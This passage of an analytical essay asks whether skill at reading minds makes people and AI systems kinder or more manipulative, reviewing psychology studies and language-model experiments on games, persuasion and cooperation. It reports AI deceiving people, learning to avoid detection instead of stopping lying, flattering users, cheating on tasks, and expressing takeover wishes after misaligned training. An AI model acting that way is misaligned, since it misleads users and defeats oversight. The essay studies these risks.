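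Even if Batson is right about what concern does, understanding someone doesn't always produce it. In his later work, he held that people feel concern when they see that someone is in need and value that person's welfare. This view is close to the amplification account, since people must already care about the person.

Some findings favor the rival view. The ReSource courses in perspective-taking and compassion raised compassion for people who had suffered by about the same amount. Children who discussed immigrant characters' thoughts and feelings then shared more with an immigrant child. Rix and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better mentalizing was associated with less aggression of every kind except bullying. These results also fit the amplification view if most people already wish others well.

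Other findings are hard to reconcile with any strong version of the view that skill at reading minds makes people kinder. Three-year-olds who learned about false beliefs used the knowledge to win candy. People who thought about their rivals' point of view took more than those who didn't. Adults with psychopathic traits read minds nearly as well as others but care less about other people. A weaker version, in which understanding brings out concern that most people already have, fits nearly all the evidence.

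That version and the amplification view differ mainly in what they predict for people who have little concern for others. If understanding only brings out existing concern, improving these people's skill should make little difference to how they treat others. If skill amplifies motives, it should make the selfish ones more effective at exploiting people. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognize emotions might only make them better manipulators, but their study did not include any training.

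## Whether the human findings carry over to AI systems

The worry about teaching callous boys to read emotions could also apply to AI. Companies are building assistants that predict what their users believe, want and feel, an ability known as social modeling. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, an early account of what could follow, Street (2024) concludes that accurate social modeling brings both opportunities and risks, depending on the context. If someone asks for help with a tax return, an assistant is more useful if it can tell whether they want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation of how taxes work, but the same ability could help it deceive or flatter them.

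Others are more confident, usually because optimists compare AI with ordinary people and pessimists compare it with psychopaths.

### The hopeful argument

1. People who are better at reading minds treat others better.
2. Something causes this link.
3. The same cause operates in the AI systems that companies train.
4. So AI systems will become kinder as their social modeling improves.

The first premise is only weakly true. Children who read minds well are slightly more helpful and more likely to defend victims of bullying, but they also lie slightly more or better, and they bully about as much as other children. As broader support, Street mentions that humans read minds better and cooperate more than other primates. But humans also have language, laws and long childhoods, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference explains the cooperation.

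Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose some parents talk a lot about feelings, and this makes their children both perceptive and kind. A course that improved only the children's perceptiveness would not make them kinder. Whether better social modeling would make an AI kinder therefore depends on what links perceptiveness to kindness in people.

Most current assistants are language models. Developers first train a model to predict human writing (pre-training), then reinforce the responses that people prefer (post-training). The table lists four possible causes of the link in humans and their nearest counterparts in a language model.

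| Possible cause in people | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Would better social modeling alone make it kinder? |
|---|---|---|
| The same upbringing and language teach children about minds and about kindness | Pre-training on human writing | No |
| Understanding someone's distress triggers sympathy | Internal states that work like emotions, if it has any | Yes, if those states affect how it treats people |
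| Perceptive people foresee resentment and protect their reputation | Post-training on human approval | Only where people can detect and penalize bad conduct |
| Most people already care about others, and skill helps them act on it | Whatever concern for people its training has produced | Yes, if the concern is there |

**Upbringing and language.** Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pre-trained model to an author who has to understand every character in a story. In one story a model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what Linda doesn't know and how David could take advantage of it. Parents who talk to a child about feelings usually also want the child to be kind. A model learns from a far more mixed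 group of writers, so it gets better at predicting both kindness and exploitation.

In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) argues that AI systems lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion because, as far as anyone has shown, they can't feel anything. But predicting how a model will behave depends more on whether something in it does what sympathy does in people. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report that its Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such expressions, and they think the model is predicting how a human would react.

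States like these could affect what a model does whether or not it feels anything. But both examples are reactions to the model's own situation, so they don't show that a model that recognizes Tom's fear will try harder to help him. Post-training could also teach it sympathetic phrases that don't affect the rest of its behavior.

**Reputation.** Human approval in post-training works a little like a reputation, but a rater often sees only the model's answer, whereas Tom may find out weeks later that Ruth misled him. A model that predicts approval well can therefore score highly by telling people what they want to hear. Street gives the example of a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. Better social modeling would help the model work out which answer would flatter that voter.

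In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes debates with himself whether human honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI might be able to ensure that nobody ever found out. But people also take pride in being honest, and some are guided by how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't punish anyone. Economic games give each side some support, since people offer less when the other player can no longer refuse, but the average offer doesn't fall to zero.

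**Existing concern.** Byrnes says evolution gave people the social instincts that stop most of them from being ruthless. A language model didn't evolve these instincts, but it may acquire something similar by imitating people, and developers reinforce helpful conduct in post-training. This is the most promising of the four causes because developers can work on it directly. But if it explains the link in humans, an AI's kindness will come from the training that instilled the concern, and better social modeling will only help the AI act on it. If post-training has produced only a convincing imitation of concern, better social modeling will make it more convincing.

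### The fearful argument

The pessimistic argument is that AI systems will exploit people as psychopaths do, because both can recognize emotions without sharing them.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, argue that research on artificial empathy promotes "sociopathic behaviors" because it concentrates on understanding emotions or performing sympathy and overlooks feeling. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article about work by some of the same researchers, adds that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas an AI has no pain or death to fear.

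The claim about psychopaths' understanding is only roughly right, since people with stronger psychopathic traits do slightly worse on mentalizing tests. This weakens the argument only a little, because exploiting people often takes little insight and an AI may not have the same deficit. But it makes human psychopaths a poor guide to how much harm a callous and highly perceptive system could do.

A bigger problem is that psychopathy involves much more than a lack of feeling for others. Nerantzi lists the 20 items on the standard checklist, and only three measure that lack: shallow emotion, lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Someone with the maximum score on those three and zero on the rest would get 6 points, far below the 30 needed for a diagnosis. Other items include lying, conning people, living off others, craving stimulation and acting on impulse, so psychopaths exploit people partly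 by definition.

Psychopathic people also want money, status, excitement or other things they can get by exploiting others. A pocket calculator lacks affective empathy too, but it has no goal that exploiting people would serve. Nerantzi accepts the comparison only for "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and strategic without being erratic or impulsive. This fits Carla, who uses people's nervousness in pay negotiations. But the AI systems Nerantzi has in mind pursue goals that people assign to them, so whether one behaves like Carla depends on the goal. If a system's only goal is to give Tom accurate information about the budget cuts, frightening him would not help achieve it.

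Christov-Moore and his coauthors think AI needs to be vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable describes a 2019 proposal by two of the coauthors, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, to give an AI internal variables that represent its health. Good actions would keep these variables in balance, and bad actions would disrupt them. Damasio says an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

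If that worked, the AI would have a reason to care about Tom's fear as well as recognize it. But an AI that protects its own condition could also have a reason to do so even when that hurts Tom. Crable similarly argues that threatening an AI with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid detection. Even among people, sharing someone's distress doesn't always lead to helping. In a more extreme example from Byrnes, an AI that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip.

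A stronger argument for pessimism doesn't depend on psychopaths. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI system can achieve difficult things either by imitating people or by searching for whatever actions best achieve an objective. A system that searches will deceive people whenever this helps, unless its designers find a way to prevent it. If they penalize lying, it may learn to avoid getting caught instead. Byrnes thinks current language models avoid this problem because they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to rely on search.

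A commenter on the essay objected that people pursue long-term goals without being ruthless, so a system that learned from them might do the same. The commenter also pointed out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, so imitation may explain less of what models can do than Byrnes claims. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith agrees that alien motives are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard, but argues that nobody needs to build such a system. Studies of empathy in psychopaths can't settle this dispute, because it is about how developers will train AI and what they will train it to do.

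### Can any level of skill serve any goal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. Modeling other people's minds is a kind of prediction, so the thesis covers it. An AI could understand people superbly and have making paperclips as its only final goal, in which case it would use its understanding of people to get more paperclips.

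The thesis fits Hume's view of motivation, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some beliefs can move an agent to act without any desire, the agent might have stronger desires that override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs and desires.

This is also an answer to Nagel and Murdoch. Even if they are right that fully understanding someone makes you care, an AI could predict what Tom will do and plan around it without understanding him that fully. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

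If Bostrom is right, skill at reading people doesn't guarantee kindness. But he says only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are equally likely or equally easy to build. A system that understands people and is indifferent to them may be possible, but training a model on human writing may not usually produce one.

### Do models inherit human links between traits?

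Bostrom suggests that we could partly predict an AI's motives if its makers copied it from a human brain, though he warns that copying or later changes could corrupt those motives. A language model learns from an enormous record of what people say and do, though it isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Marks and colleagues argue that this teaches it to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

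Marks and his coauthors use this idea to explain why models expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world after researchers trained them to write insecure computer code. They write that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other", so the training pushed the model toward a malicious character. The models didn't change in this way when the researchers' prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions.

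If a model inherits links between traits from human writing, it might also inherit the link between perceptiveness and kindness. But that link is weak in people, with a correlation of about .19 in the studies of children. If human writing contained the same correlation, a character two standard deviations more perceptive than average would be only 0.38 standard deviations kinder. Thousands of examples of kind or unkind behavior in post-training would probably matter far more. The link may also be weaker in writing than in life, because novels contain many brilliant manipulators.

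Stories about AI could make this worse. When Marks and his coauthors gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, the model continued it with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AI in such stories. A model that learns about AI from these stories may associate intelligence in machines with coldness. The researchers recommend adding stories about AI behaving well to the training data.

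On their account, developers' purpose in teaching social modeling should matter more than the skill itself. Suppose one company trains a model to notice when Tom is afraid and sell him insurance he doesn't need, while another trains one to notice the same fear and reassure him. The first model should become more like a con artist in other situations too, and the second more like a good friend. This would be a bigger effect than the neutral-tool account allows, since on that account learning to read people doesn't change motives.

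Some evidence suggests that models inherit groups of traits that occur together in people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few dozen answers to personality questionnaires, and the models' answers about empathy, moral dilemmas and deception shifted in ways that resembled the pattern in 318 people. But these traits don't always change together. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) made one model more exploitative and callous without making it more deceptive.

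### Outside the human range

Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had nearly the same structure. Correlations found in studies of people hold within that cluster and under conditions nearly everyone shares. People have roughly similar abilities, can deal with only a few others at a time, and depend on others who can retaliate. Some AI systems may not share any of these conditions.

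Greater skill at reading minds could change what a manipulator can do. According to Street, most people can follow about five levels of thoughts about thoughts. "I think you believe that she knows" has three. She cites an experiment with simulated negotiators in which scores rose with each extra level, up to the fifth. Tom can often work out what Ruth intends because he understands people about as well as she does. He would have less protection against a system that understood him much better than he understood it.

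The number of copies of a model matters too. Suppose a dishonest request works on one person in a thousand. Greg has 50 colleagues, so if he tries it on all of them, it will probably fail every time and hurt his reputation. If copies of one model made the same request in ten million conversations, it would work about 10,000 times, and most of the people involved would never meet and discuss it. Copies can spread good conduct just as widely. A model that was slightly better than most doctors at noticing when patients were too embarrassed to mention a symptom could help a great many people.

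AI systems also have different incentives from people. Marks and colleagues consider a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to adopt whichever personality holds a particular user's attention, even if none of those personalities is trying to do so. In that case, looking for a manipulative character in the model would not reveal the problem. An assistant may also use its skill for somebody else's ends. Greg has to rely on his own understanding of Tom, but an AI assistant that reads Tom far better could advise him. Even if perceptive people tended to be kind, that would protect Tom less once unkind people could get the same skill from an assistant. Street warns that people without access to such assistants could be at a serious disadvantage in negotiations.

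The argument that skill at reading minds would make AI systems manipulative is no more reliable than the argument that it would make them kind, since both rely on what particular groups of people are like. A system with much greater skill than people have and a reliable concern for them could treat them better than anyone does now, because it would make fewer of the mistakes that kind people make when they misread others.

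Human psychology's usefulness as a guide will depend on how developers train future systems. Marks and his coauthors expect that much more post-training will make models less like the human writing they started from, especially if developers train them for work with no human parallel, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once. They say they noticed no decline in how well their account predicted behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

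## What language models show about social skill and conduct

Researchers can test language models directly instead of relying on comparisons with people. They can tell a model to be greedy, run a negotiation, and then run it again with different instructions about how to think, which nobody could do with a person. The experiments so far suggest that a model's conduct depends more on its training and instructions than on how well it reads minds, but few of them measured both skill and conduct.

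### How well models read minds

In 2024 Michal Kosinski argued that mentalizing can emerge from learning statistical patterns in language, citing models' success on false-belief tasks. James Strachan's team gave models a larger set of tests that year. Critics had already found that small changes to the stories could make models fail. These results come from models that companies have since replaced.

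The basic test is now too easy for the best models. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a nearly 100% chance that a character would look for an object where she believed it to be. Adults do worse on this kind of task because knowing where the object really is affects their answers.

Language models still do poorly on harder tests. Suppose someone asks where Ruth thinks Tom thinks Carla thinks Greg thinks the report is. This fourth-order question mentions four beliefs, but if all four people watched the report being moved and saw each other watching, a model only has to remember where the report went. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in one popular test required a separate event for each belief. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions without this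 shortcut and gave them to four recent models. The models averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%.

People also did poorly in a small pilot, answering about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, although they couldn't reread the stories. This casts some doubt on the claim that most people can follow five levels of thoughts about thoughts, since earlier tests may have allowed the same shortcut.

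### Can models use what they understand?

A model might answer questions about minds correctly without being able to use the answers. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The other player is a simple program that treats whatever it's told as true and picks the proposal that best fits its preferences. The persuader can't lie, but has to reveal some facts and hold back others. Ruth does something similar when she doesn't tell Tom which department faces the cuts.

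When persuaders could see what the other player knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. When persuaders had to find this out by asking, people won 29%, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which often revealed facts without asking anything.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the kind of mentalizing people use to plan. But o1-preview won 16 of 20 games when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. It could apparently use the information once it was forced to ask, so the problem looks more like a weak tendency to ask than a missing ability. However, just hinting that it could ask questions didn't help.

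Newer models have closed at least part of this gap. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make others believe something by planning and acting. GPT-5 did better than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well at acting as at answering questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when it had to act.

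In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found that GPT-5.4 still had trouble working out an opponent's beliefs from experience. The test used repeated games of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. When the researchers told the model what its opponent expected it to do, it made the best choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. When it had to infer those expectations from past moves, its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have been off by only about 11.

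The 96.3% isn't much evidence of understanding either, because a model could use the supplied belief by following a simple rule such as "hide where the seeker doesn't expect you". The opponents were algorithms, and a model trained on human writing may be better at reading people. Still, a high score on stories doesn't guarantee that a model can work out what an unfamiliar opponent is thinking.

### Varying mentalizing and motive separately

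*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether skill at reading minds amplifies motives. Two agents split $10 in an ultimatum game with up to five rounds, so a responder who refused one offer could wait for another. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. They also had the agents decide without reasoning, think step by step, or work out their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. They ran ten games for each combination of nine motive pairs, five reasoning conditions and six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, for a total of 2,700 games.

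The main score measured how far an agent's behavior was from the target for its assigned motive. Greedy proposers, for example, were supposed to keep at least 70% of the money, fair ones half and selfless ones at most 30%. Proposers that thought about the other player's mind came about 16 cents closer to their targets than those that thought step by step. But proposers that didn't reason at all also came 14 cents closer than the step-by-step group, so thinking about the other player's mind beat not reasoning by only about 2 cents.

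Seven of the eight significant effects of reasoning method also disappeared when the researchers allowed for similarities between games played under the same conditions, but the effects of the proposer's assigned motive remained. This suggests that motive mattered more than reasoning method. However, the score measures how well an agent plays its role, not how kind it is, so a greedy agent that demands $9 gets a perfect score.

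A smaller follow-up on newer models is more useful here because it reports how the players split the money. The table shows the proposer's share over ten games, with no reasoning and with reasoning about both players' minds.

| Proposer and responder | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentalizing | Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8, mentalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, facing fair | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
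| Greedy, facing selfless | 85% | 55% | 90% | 89% |
| Selfless, facing fair | 17% | 36% | 0% | 30% |
| Selfless, facing greedy | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

Where mentalizing made much difference in these games, it moved the split closer to even. If it amplified motives, greedy proposers should instead have kept more when they mentalized, and selfless ones less. GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model, kept more from selfless partners when it mentalized but less from fair ones.

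This is only weak evidence against amplification. Both players reasoned in the same way, so a proposer who understood the responder better may also have faced a better-prepared one. Telling a model to think about minds also doesn't necessarily make it better at reading them, just as Epley's instructions didn't make people better at it. And the prompt told every proposer, even the selfless ones, to maximize its own share, so longer reasoning may have given the selfless agents more opportunity to act on that instruction.

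### Does step-by-step reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some money or puts it in a pool, which the researchers double and divide equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they put in.

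| Models compared | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o became much less cooperative when the researchers made it reason in several steps, contributing only 33% of the time with 15 steps. So reasoning itself can reduce cooperation, although it barely did so in Claude. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't show this on its own, because the two models differ in more than reasoning.

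*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but less consistent pattern in a 15-round version where players could pay to reward or punish each other. Out of 20 tokens, Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. But o3-mini's average rose from 9.3 to 12.6 when the researchers increased its reasoning effort from low to high. Its choices also became more extreme. At high effort, it contributed at least 15 tokens about two thirds of the time and 5 or fewer about 30% of the time.

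Neither experiment shows that better mentalizing makes models selfish. In a single round of the public goods game, keeping the money pays best whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money doesn't need to read their minds. The reasoning models may just have been better at identifying the choice that pays best.

In newer models, more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Google's models became more cooperative over successive generations, while OpenAI's small models became less so.

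Some models cooperated only while it could benefit them. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of a ten-round game, then never in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. This pattern resembles strategic fairness in people. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, although it too could presumably work out that the game was about to end.

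*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all adjust strongly to their partners. How the partner played had the largest effect, and the models also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. A single cooperation rate can therefore mislead, because a model that seems selfish with one partner may be generous with another.

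### Persuasion and the effects of training

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI's social skill on real people. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show that AI can be very effective at influencing people.

It is less clear how much of that influence comes from mentalizing. Moore and colleagues point out that in open-ended conversations, a model may succeed with arguments that work on most people, without adapting them to anyone in particular. We also can't infer the model's motive from the donations. A model that raises money for charity because somebody asked it to might use the same skill to sell Tom insurance he doesn't need, or it might refuse. To find out, researchers would have to give the model different requests and see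 which ones it accepted.

Training can change what a model does with its abilities. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. The advice training was about ethics, not reading minds, although giving good advice requires some understanding of the people involved. So the experiment is good evidence that developers can improve conduct, but it doesn't show that mentalizing stayed the same.

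Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) shows that current models differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both Gemini models are Google's, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats in these scenarios. Cheating on a task is also different from manipulating a person. A model could fake a software test result without modeling anyone's mind, and one that never cheats might still flatter its users.

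### Why questionnaires are a poor guide to models' motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an indirect reason not to trust what models say about their own motives, though asking them would be much easier than observing their conduct. The models in the study read about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided, and then rated the doctor's motives for keeping quiet or reporting it. When the doctor reported the fraud, the models usually rated concern for others higher, and self-interest or malice lower, than people did.

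The researchers also used the internal activity of one model, Gemma 4 12B, to estimate how strongly it represented each motive. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal estimate of concern for others was 0.05, but the model's rating was equivalent to 0.79. For duty, the internal estimate was 0.69 and the rating was equivalent to 1.18. The model's low ratings for malice and self-interest did not differ significantly from the internal estimates, so the ratings did not appear to understate either motive.

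The models were rating a doctor, not themselves, and the internal readings may miss part of what a model represents. But if a model's ratings can overstate a stranger's virtue, they could also overstate its own. Yadav and colleagues also cite research by Han's team that found a mismatch between how models describe their personalities and how they behave. A model that calls itself compassionate on a questionnaire may therefore be no kinder than one that doesn't.

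The same bias could make models worse at reading people. When Gemma explained in its own words why an employee had reported colleagues' misconduct or kept quiet, it mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues at most 1% of the time, while people mentioned one 8.5–16.3% of the time. When the story gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55–93% of cases. If Tom asked such a model why Ruth keeps mentioning that management is watching, it might assume she was trying to help.

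### The study nobody has done

None of these studies tests whether models with higher mentalizing scores help or manipulate people more often. Affonso's comes closest, but it measures strategic depth using games that reward thinking several steps ahead, which is only part of mentalizing, and cooperation in a game is only one kind of helping.

Comparing existing models would not be enough to show whether social skill and conduct are related. With 25 models, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about .53 or stronger. For the same chance of detecting one of .19, the correlation between mentalizing and helping in children, they would need about 215 models. Models from the same company also share data and training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

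A better study would train many copies of one model. Half would practice working out what people think, and the other half would practice equally hard problems that don't involve people. Within each half, the researchers would train some copies to care about users, some to be indifferent to them, and some to make sales at users' expense. They would need several copies of each combination, because the same training can turn out differently each time. They would also have to check that practice at working out what people think had improved that skill without changing the models' motives.

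Each copy would then talk to volunteers. Some would have needs that weren't obvious, and others would be people the copy could profit by misleading. Judges who didn't know how a copy had been trained would record how often it tried to help or mislead people and how often it succeeded. If skill amplifies motives, the practice should make the sales copies better at misleading people. If understanding people leads to caring about them, those copies should mislead people less.
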